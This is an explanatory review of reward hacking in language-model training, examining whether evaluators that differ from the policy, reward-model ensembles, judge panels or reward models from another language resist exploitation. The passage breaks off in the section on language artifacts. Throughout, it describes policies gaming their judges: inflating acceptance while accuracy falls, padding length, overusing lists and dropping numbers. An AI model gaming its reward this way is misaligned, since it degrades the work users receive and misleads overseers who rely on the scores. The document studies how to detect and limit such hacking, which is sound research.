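# Does an evaluator that differs from the policy resist reward hacking better?

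## What it means for an evaluator to differ from the policy

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises its score by exploiting the scorer's errors, without doing the task any better. It arises in language models because much of their later training consists of writing answers to be scored, often by another language model, which makes mistakes. A common remedy is to pick a scorer unlike the model in training, in the hope that the two will not miss the same errors. Researchers have tried this in many forms, but their results are easy to misread because a scorer can differ from the model in several respects and can be "better" in several senses.

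### A model that writes and a model that grades

When a model is trained to solve maths problems, a second model can grade its solutions. The model being trained is called the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family this way, on grade-school word problems. The grader, whose weights stayed fixed, read each problem with its proposed solution and answered Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct. It had no answer key. In one problem, Randy had 5 pictures, Peter had 3 more than Randy, and Quincy had 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The grader scored this solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted it.

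An evaluator is anything that scores a policy's outputs. Wang's grader is a judge, meaning a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade in words or numbers. A reward model is a language model with a different last layer, which outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. It is trained on pairs of answers to score the one people preferred above the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer the first answer, and if the first answer's score is 2 higher, the chance is about 88%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, according to Lambert's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human preferences, then train the first model to score highly on the second.

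The experiments repeatedly use four optimization methods. Best-of-n involves no training: the policy writes n answers, and the one the evaluator scores highest is returned. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that moves the policy in small steps towards answers that score higher than expected, and it needs an extra network to estimate the expected score. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) replaces that network with a comparison inside a group. Wang's policy wrote eight solutions per problem, and each solution's reward was its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the judge scored one faulty solution 1 and the other seven 0, the faulty one would get about +2.6 and the rest about −0.4, so one solution that the judge wrongly accepts can dominate the update. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of answers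 instead of scores, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. An evaluator can still decide which answer in each pair is preferred.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Wang could see the hacking because maths problems have exact answers. These served as the gold evaluator, the more trusted check used to measure hacking. In one run, the policy had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, and the usual measure of its size) and the judge had 1.5 billion. Over 150 training steps, the share of test solutions that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, rose from 45% to 99%.

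Most tasks have no answer key, and human grading is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of human graders. This gold evaluator, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. This later stage, in which the training score still rises but true quality stalls or drops, is called overoptimization.

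To plot the effect they needed a measure of how much optimization had taken place, and they used KL divergence. It is the average, over the answers the optimized policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become since the start. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's average gold score set to 0, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

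reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score. The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy's size and data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best-of-n peak at d = α/2β, with height α²/4β, and a reinforcement-learning peak at d = exp(α/β − 1).

For best-of-n the divergence follows directly from n, as log n − (n − 1)/n, so an example is easy to work through. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

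| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sampling 60,000 answers here would give worse results than sampling 10. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies withstood more optimization. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held up when tested at n = 60,000.

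The curves average over many questions, and the scores for a single question are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55.

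Later work kept this design but changed its components. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and related algorithms, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how much the amount of preference data limits useful optimization. In their account, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times the data therefore raises the divergence at which the gain stops growing by only about 2.3 units.

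The 2022 study by Gao and colleagues did not test whether an evaluator unlike the policy helps. It varied the size of the proxy, the amount of data used to train it and, briefly, the size of the policy, but the policy, proxy and gold evaluator were all GPT-3-type models. Gao and colleagues listed correlation between reward models as a reason the synthetic set-up might not carry over to real ones. If the proxy and gold evaluator make the same mistake, it cannot show up in the gold curve.

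### Eight ways to differ

An evaluator can differ from the policy, or from another evaluator, in at least these respects:

- random seed, which fixes a model's initial weights and the sample of data it trains on
- training data, for instance which collection of human preferences a reward model learned from
- language, as when a reward model learns from English preferences and scores answers in another language
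- model family, meaning models that one developer released under one name, such as Qwen, Llama or Gemma, and that usually share data and methods
- size
- starting checkpoint, the exact set of weights from which fine-tuning began, which can differ even inside one family
- type of metric: an exact-answer check, a learned number, a written verdict
- information, such as whether the evaluator sees a reference answer.

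Experiments that change only one of these are rare. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied only the random seed. They pretrained five copies of a model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and assistant dialogue. So even a very small difference in how evaluators are trained can substantially change which answers they select.

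Other comparisons change several things at once. Wang added one judge smaller than the policy, but it also came from another family (Qwen3 instead of Qwen2.5) and used another chat template. Wang notes that this comparison cannot separate size from family. The 17 reward models that *RewardBench 2* (2025) used in PPO training varied in base model, training data and training settings. Such studies can show that a different evaluator did better, but not which difference was responsible.

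### Less biased, harder to exploit, a better teacher

People who recommend an evaluator that differs from the policy may be claiming that it is less biased towards the policy, that it is harder to exploit, or that it trains a better policy, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Evaluator bias is a measurement problem. *Llama 2* (2023) compared Meta's chat model with ChatGPT using Meta's own reward models, then repeated the comparison with GPT-4 because the reward models might favor Meta's model. Under GPT-4 the win rate was lower but still above 60%. Changing the judge was a sensible correction for this kind of favoritism, which is related to self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above what their quality warrants. But the comparison does not show what would happen if a policy trained against GPT-4's verdicts for thousands of steps.

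An evaluator unrelated to the policy can be very easy to exploit. One of Wang's Qwen policies trained against a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 60% to 91% while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 11%. Wang did not measure favoritism, but the two models came from different families, so a shared family did not cause the rise in acceptance.

An evaluator that resists exploitation may still train a policy poorly. If it gave every answer the same score, it would be impossible to exploit, but a policy would learn nothing from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a less trivial version of this. A reward model's accuracy depends only on whether it ranks answers in the right order, but the speed of learning also depends on how far apart it scores the answers the policy is likely to write. If those scores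 are nearly the same, training is very slow even when every ranking is correct. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. Because different policies write different answers, a reward model that trains one policy well can train another slowly. In some of the paper's experiments, a proxy trained a better policy than the true reward did because its scores were more spread out.

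An exploitable evaluator can still improve the policy for a while. In every run of the 2022 study that peaked before falling, the policy improved until the peak, and a developer who stopped there would have kept the gain.

Developers' views have changed on whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. *Llama 2* states that, other things being equal, an improvement in the reward model translates directly into an improvement in the chat model. A year later, Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) said that a higher score on reward-model benchmarks does not necessarily lead to a better trained model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing. Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But when the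 judges were used to train policies with DPO, the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the policy's peak Elo rating was 961 with the verdict-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge.

I would not lean on the size of that gap.

The gold evaluator was itself a verdict-only model, trained by the same method as the judges that performed better. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

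### Two intuitions

The argument for using an evaluator that differs from the policy is that it is less likely to miss the policy's mistakes. An evaluator trained much like the policy will tend to find the same things plausible, including the mistakes the policy naturally makes. An evaluator with different training has different weaknesses, and the policy has to happen to exploit them before training can reinforce that behavior. Afrin and Shihab (2026) make a similar argument for several judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*: if the judges make different mistakes, a response cannot succeed by fooling only one. Suppose two judges each accept 20% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both accept only 4%. If they always err on the same answers, both accept the full 20%, and the second judge adds nothing. The argument therefore depends on how many errors the models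 share, and models with different names or developers may still share many.

The argument against using a different evaluator is that an evaluator should know what the policy knows. For this reason, *Llama 2* started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, and it warned that a mismatch in knowledge could lead to favoring hallucinations. The paper does not explain how, but one possible mechanism is that the policy has learned an obscure fact and the evaluator has not. The evaluator then cannot tell the fact from a fluent falsehood, and may well reward the falsehood.

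*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) takes the same idea further and feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model throughout training. The paper includes a proof that this lowers an upper bound on the reward model's error, provided the added signal is at least partly aligned with the true reward. Lowering this bound reduces the maximum possible error, but the actual error may not shrink.

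## Ensembles of reward models and panels of judges

Developers can't easily predict which mistakes an evaluator will make, so picking a single evaluator because it differs from the policy is partly guesswork. They can instead use several evaluators at once. Researchers call a group of reward models used this way an ensemble, and a group of judges a panel. The same arithmetic applies to both.

### Three ways to combine scores

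Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one reward:

- mean: the average of the scores
- worst case: the lowest of the scores
- disagreement penalty: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

The constant λ sets how much disagreement costs, and 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n tests. Suppose five reward models score two answers as follows (the numbers are invented):

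| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Disagreement penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.8 from all five | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If the 6 is a mistake, the mean rule still picks answer A, because one large error can outweigh four accurate scores. The other two rules pick B. They would also pick B if the 6 were the only correct score, in which case their caution would lead them to the worse answer.

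All three rules need scores on a common scale, which standard training does not guarantee. Training uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt does not change the loss. If one model's scores are around 10 and another's are around 0, the worst case will nearly always come from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

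### Five fine-tuning seeds

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language models, using the set-up of Gao and colleagues. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open research models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold evaluator and labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained five proxy reward models on these labels, varying only the random seed, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data.

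In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators disagree with one another at about that rate or higher. The flipped labels made overoptimization much easier to see.

With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, all three rules reached a higher final gold score than the average single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case rule and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization in either condition, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

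Percentage gains in a reward score are hard to interpret because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The win rates are more modest. With noisy labels, answers chosen by the ensemble beat those chosen by a single proxy in about 58% of comparisons, whichever rule combined the scores. With proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the disagreement penalty.

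Under PPO, the choice of rule mattered more. After 3,000 steps with noisy labels, policies trained with the disagreement penalty won 59% to 63% of comparisons against policies trained on a single proxy, depending on the proxies' size. With the smallest proxies, of 7 million parameters, policies trained on the mean won only 51%. The two cautious rules stopped overoptimization only when combined with a small KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. A weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score.

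Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five proxies disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean score, but only about 20% with a disagreement penalty. Training on the mean apparently moved the policy towards answers that some of the proxies overrated.

In best-of-n, the proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer therefore could not have avoided overoptimization by using validation loss to pick the best proxy.

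Like the original, this design cannot detect errors that the proxies learned from the gold evaluator. If both overrate long answers, for example, exploiting that error would not lower the gold score. The experiment therefore tests whether an ensemble protects against errors from noisy or limited data, but not whether it protects against labels that are consistently wrong.

### Pretraining seeds

Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion. They used human labels instead of synthetic ones for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant. For a third task, summarizing news articles without contradicting them, the reward models learned from a dataset on whether one text follows from another. The reward models were versions of Google's T5 with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

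The researchers built two kinds of five-member ensemble from their 25 reward models for each task and size. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared one pretrained model and differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. In a pretraining ensemble, each member came from a separate pretraining run. The table gives best-of-n results with the mean rule. A chosen answer counts as a win if a larger reward model, based on the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, scored it above an answer from the starting policy.

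| Task | Size of each reward model | One reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant dialogue, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

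Ensembles of reward models that shared a pretraining run but were fine-tuned separately gained 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points over a single reward model. Ensembles of separately pretrained models gained 2.5 to 5.8 points, probably because models that share a pretraining run score summaries more similarly. Two 3-billion-parameter models ranked the same summary first out of 16 in 57% of cases when they shared a pretraining run, and in 40% when they did not.

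The size of the reward model mattered at least as much. On the Reddit task, a single 3-billion-parameter model did as well as an ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models, which together have slightly more parameters. On the dialogue task, the ensemble did somewhat better.

The T5-XXL evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM-2-Large, a Google model that had not seen that data, to compare answers. It too preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single reward models on both tasks, but for dialogue it found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, win rates based on PaLM-2-Large's judgments fell as policies moved further from their starting point, which revealed hacking that the T5-XXL evaluator had missed.

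Reinforcement learning pushes a policy much further than best-of-n, and it made the limits of ensembles clear. When the researchers lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 on dialogue, with reward models of 220 million parameters, the average score from the T5-XXL evaluator fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with a fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble. Pretraining the ensemble's members separately made it considerably harder to exploit, but the policy still exploited it.

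Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific tricks that the policies had learned. In the dialogue data, about 8% of answers were in list format, and annotators preferred lists no more often than they rejected them. The policy trained against the ensemble gave lists in about half of its answers. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is a simple way to avoid contradicting a source. On this task, ensembles of either kind helped only slightly.

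In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the trick. Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that members tend to disagree about borderline answers that resemble their training data, but far from that data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### What later work changed

Both experiments date from 2023 and used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters. Some later work tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) averages the weights of several reward models, so only one model has to run during training. The averaged models share a pretraining run, so WARM lacks the kind of diversity that helped most in the experiments above. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead put three scoring layers on one shared model. Under PPO, this reached about the same gold score as three separate reward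 models.

A recent retest casts more doubt on the method itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a variant of GRPO, using either one reward model or three with a disagreement penalty. A gold evaluator, either a stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano, compared each policy's answers with reference answers. The table shows how often the policy's answers won.

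| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Three, with disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
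| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model in every summarization test, and in one of them it left the policy worse than before training. The ensemble of three did better on general instructions, but mainly because training on a single reward model made the policy worse, while training on the ensemble left it about the same.

These results do not overturn the earlier ones. The ensemble was a baseline for Ono and colleagues' proposed method, and four of its six results come from a single run. It had three members, and Coste and colleagues had found that four worked noticeably better than three. Its members were also smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable. But size does not explain the worst result, since three full-sized reward models scored 5.9% in the same test. The results show at least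 that the 2023 finding that cautious ensembles always match or beat a single reward model does not hold in every training set-up.

### Why shared errors limit an ensemble

Afrin and Shihab work out mathematically how much shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging. Suppose J judges score a response, and the error of each judge has variance σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², and taking the mean divides the total by J². So

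variance of the mean error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The first term shrinks as judges join the panel, but the second approaches ρσ² and stays there. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of fully independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The average error of five judges with ρ = 0.5 has variance 0.6σ², so the panel is equivalent to about 1.67 independent judges. With that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ = 2 independent judges.

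| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.08 | 1.82 | 1.29 |
| No limit | No limit | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |

The formula describes the error on a typical response, whereas reward hacking involves responses selected for their high scores. Afrin and Shihab therefore also study best-of-n selection by the panel's mean score, writing K for the number of responses. They assume that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If v is the variance of the mean error, the expected amount by which the panel overrates the chosen response is then at most

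√(2v log K)

plus any constant error that applies to all responses to the prompt, which cannot affect the choice between them. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most twice the square-root term. The reasoning is that a search can do no worse than land on the response with the largest error, and the largest of K random errors grows only slowly with K.

One judge choosing among 16 responses has the same bound as five judges with ρ = 0.5 choosing among about 100, because 16^1.67 is about 102. Five independent judges could choose among 16^5 responses, or about a million, with the same bound. Correlation therefore removes nearly all of the protection that five independent judges would offer against a search over many responses.

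The guarantee is weaker for a policy in training. Training on the scores changes the policy, so it can move towards kinds of response on which the errors are larger or more alike. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to adaptive searches, but only if the same assumptions about the errors hold at every step. They do not claim that these assumptions hold when a policy trains against the panel.

### What disagreement cannot reveal

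The disagreement penalty relies on judges disagreeing when something is wrong. If three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell the cases apart by any calculation on the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, without outside information or further assumptions, a panel's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share.

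Disagreement can even give the wrong impression. If no judge is systematically stricter than another, the expected variance of the scores around their mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. Adding the variance of the mean error always gives σ², so when one falls the other rises. With five judges and σ² = 1:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Disagreement | Variance of the mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
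| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

When a panel's members err together, their agreement therefore looks like confidence, and a disagreement penalty hardly changes the score. This fits the results for the list-format answers, which every member rewarded. The worst-case rule fails for the same reason, since the lowest of five inflated scores is still inflated.

Detecting an error that panel members share requires evidence from outside the panel, such as exact answers or human ratings. Another model can help, but it can also make mistakes. If it underrates an answer that every panel member scored correctly, the whole panel will appear to have overrated that answer. The members' errors will then look more alike than they are.

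### Do different families make different errors?

How much a mixed panel helps depends on ρ, which several groups have tried to measure. Afrin and Shihab tested three DeBERTa reward models, one Gemma and one Mistral. They left a Llama-family reward model out of every ensemble and used it as a proxy for true quality. Two small policies each generated up to 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts.

A panel of four models from all three families overrated the chosen answers less than a single DeBERTa model did, by 33% for one policy and 46% for the other. It was only a little better at picking good answers, since the gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one shrank by just 10% and 16%. The panel's effective size was about 1.5, although the Llama model's errors may have lowered that estimate.

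The audit does not show whether the improvement came from mixing model families. The only two-member panels consisted of two DeBERTa models, so there was no mixed pair to compare them with. Afrin and Shihab withdrew an earlier conclusion about this.

A second audit avoided the imperfect check by using maths problems with exact answers, and tested all 31 combinations of five judges. Only 3% of the policy's answers were correct. Averaging all five judges led to a correct choice on 10% of the 120 test problems, about 3 percentage points more than a typical single judge. The worst-case rule and the disagreement penalty each reached 10.8%, which was not a reliable improvement on averaging.

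Much larger samples exist for ordinary question answering. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to count how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

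They then estimated what makes two models agree on errors. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered far more there. If two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was about 13.5 points higher. This is a problem for panels made up of the best models from rival companies, because the most accurate models overlap most in their remaining errors.

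The overlap also distorts grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. It was worth 2.4 and 2.5 on two related tasks, and 2.0 when the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

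Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families, at about 0.44 compared with an average of 0.39. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, the highest being Claude and Gemini at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family made the panel look more diverse but lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9. The gap between same-family and cross-family pairs was wider on the chatbot answers, at 0.11, so it also depends on the task.

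Averaging also diluted the strongest judge:

| Task | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, first dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Without labeled data, a developer may not know which judge is best, and a panel can still beat the average judge. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by accuracy and modeling each judge's habits. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what nine independent judges would have achieved. Even when the judges were unanimous, 9% of their verdicts on the first dataset were wrong.

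Ambiguous questions are not the main cause of these errors, because the effective number rose only to 2.7 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Some of the errors may still reflect ambiguous questions on which people also split.

Kim and Kohli both measured errors on fixed questions, without training a policy to raise its score. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a training experiment. The reward averaged verdicts from Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models, but accuracy on maths problems still eventually fell while the reward kept rising.

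### What an ensemble costs

Every member of an ensemble scores every response, so five full-sized reward models need about five times as much computation for scoring as one. The effect on total training time can be small, because generating text and updating the policy also take time. Ono and colleagues measured almost the same time per step with one reward model as with three smaller ones, but full-sized members would need more memory.

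Building an ensemble can take more compute than running it. Fine-tuning five copies of an existing model takes fairly little, which was part of its appeal to Coste and colleagues. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better, but they required five pretraining runs, and few developers would do that for a large model just to get a more reliable reward. Using existing models from other families avoids the extra pretraining, but additional judges soon stop adding much. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, five provided 90% of the full panel's independent information.

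The worst-case rule and the disagreement penalty lower the reward for any answer on which the members differ, including good but unusual answers. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile seems to depend on how reliable the members are. In the Reddit experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, the worst-case rule did slightly better than the mean with pretraining ensembles of the smallest reward models, with a win rate of 72.7% compared with 72.1%. With the largest reward models, it did worse than the mean, at 88.3% compared with 90.0%.

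## Reward models trained in another language

Human preference data are expensive to collect, and most of what exists is in English. A developer training a policy in Turkish or Vietnamese may therefore have to use a reward model trained on preferences in another language. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) found that such a reward model sometimes gave better results than one trained in the policy's own language. They suggested that a reward model from another language is harder for the policy to exploit.

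### Every reward model with every policy

Their main task was summarization in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, with human ratings of summaries in each language. For each language, they fine-tuned mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion parameters, into a starting policy and a reward model. They then tried all 36 pairings of policy and reward model. A second task, chatbot dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian, used a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

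In both tasks, the policy and the reward model came from the same multilingual model. They differed only in the language of their later training data, and in the documents and raters that came with each language. Models from different families would differ much more.

Wu and colleagues optimized the summaries with best-of-64 and with PPO. For dialogue they relied on best-of-64, because PPO barely helped. PaLM-2-L, a larger model, compared each result with an answer from the starting policy, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table shows the results of these comparisons for the best-of-64 summaries.

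| Reward model's language | German policy | English policy | Spanish policy | Russian policy | Turkish policy | Vietnamese policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 50.8% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 63.0% | 60.4% |
| English | 56.4% | 55.5% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 67.2% | 63.1% |
| Spanish | 51.9% | 51.2% | 62.4% | 66.0% | 64.4% | 57.5% |
| Russian | 48.1% | 46.5% | 59.2% | 63.6% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
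| Turkish | 53.3% | 52.9% | 62.6% | 66.6% | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| Vietnamese | 46.5% | 48.2% | 60.0% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 58.0% |

In 17 of the 30 mismatched combinations, the borrowed reward model beat the policy's own. The English one was best for all six policies.

Native or advanced speakers also judged the English and Spanish results. After PPO, eight of the ten reward models borrowed from another language had a higher win rate than the one in the policy's own language. The largest gap was for English summaries, where the Vietnamese reward model had a win rate of 66.2% and the English one 61.4%. The pattern was weaker with best-of-n. For Spanish summaries, the Spanish reward model came first at 69.0%, compared with 67.4% for the English one. Each win rate is based on 250 comparisons for PPO and 100 for best-of-n, with margins of error of roughly 6 and 10 percentage points, so no single gap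 of this size is strong evidence.

### A better reward model or a helpful mismatch?

A reward model trained in another language can outperform one trained in the policy's language simply because it is a better reward model. The English one was trained on 14,031 rated summaries, while the others had between 7,679 and 8,741. In the human evaluation of dialogue, the Spanish reward model beat the English one by about 4 points in both languages, which also looks like a difference in quality.

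The full grid allows a fairer comparison because every reward model and every policy appears once in a matched combination and five times in mismatched ones, so differences in quality cancel out in the averages. The average win rate was 58.7% for matched combinations and 58.8% for mismatched ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 58.6% and 58.4%, and after PPO they were 59.0% and 58.4%.

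Using a reward model trained in a different language from the policy therefore brought no gain on average, and most of the cases where it seemed to help involved the English reward model. On the five non-English policies, the English reward model averaged 64.7%, the policies' own reward models 59.3%, and the other reward models from a different language 59.6%.

Wu and colleagues found that the reward models' accuracy on held-out human ratings averaged about 70% in their own language and 67% in other languages. Despite the lower accuracy, reward models trained in another language chose equally good summaries. The English reward model was about 4 points less accurate on the other five languages than those languages' own reward models, but it still produced better summaries according to PaLM-2-L. Resistance to exploitation is one possible explanation for why the lower accuracy didn't lead to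 worse summaries.

The raters are another possible explanation. A Turkish reward model can learn the habits of the people who rated the Turkish summaries, which would make it more accurate on their other ratings but no better at judging summaries. Wu and colleagues mention that the number and quality of English annotators may explain the English model's success.

### The language-artifact hypothesis

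They explain the wins of borrowed reward models by artifacts, which are accidental patterns in the training data. Suppose certain Turkish words appeared often in highly rated summaries. A Turkish reward model may then overrate any summary containing them, and a Turkish policy can learn to use them. A Spanish policy trained on the same reward model will rarely write those words, so it is unlikely to learn to exploit the error.

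Wu and colleagues did not test this directly, but they pointed to three patterns in their results that fit it.

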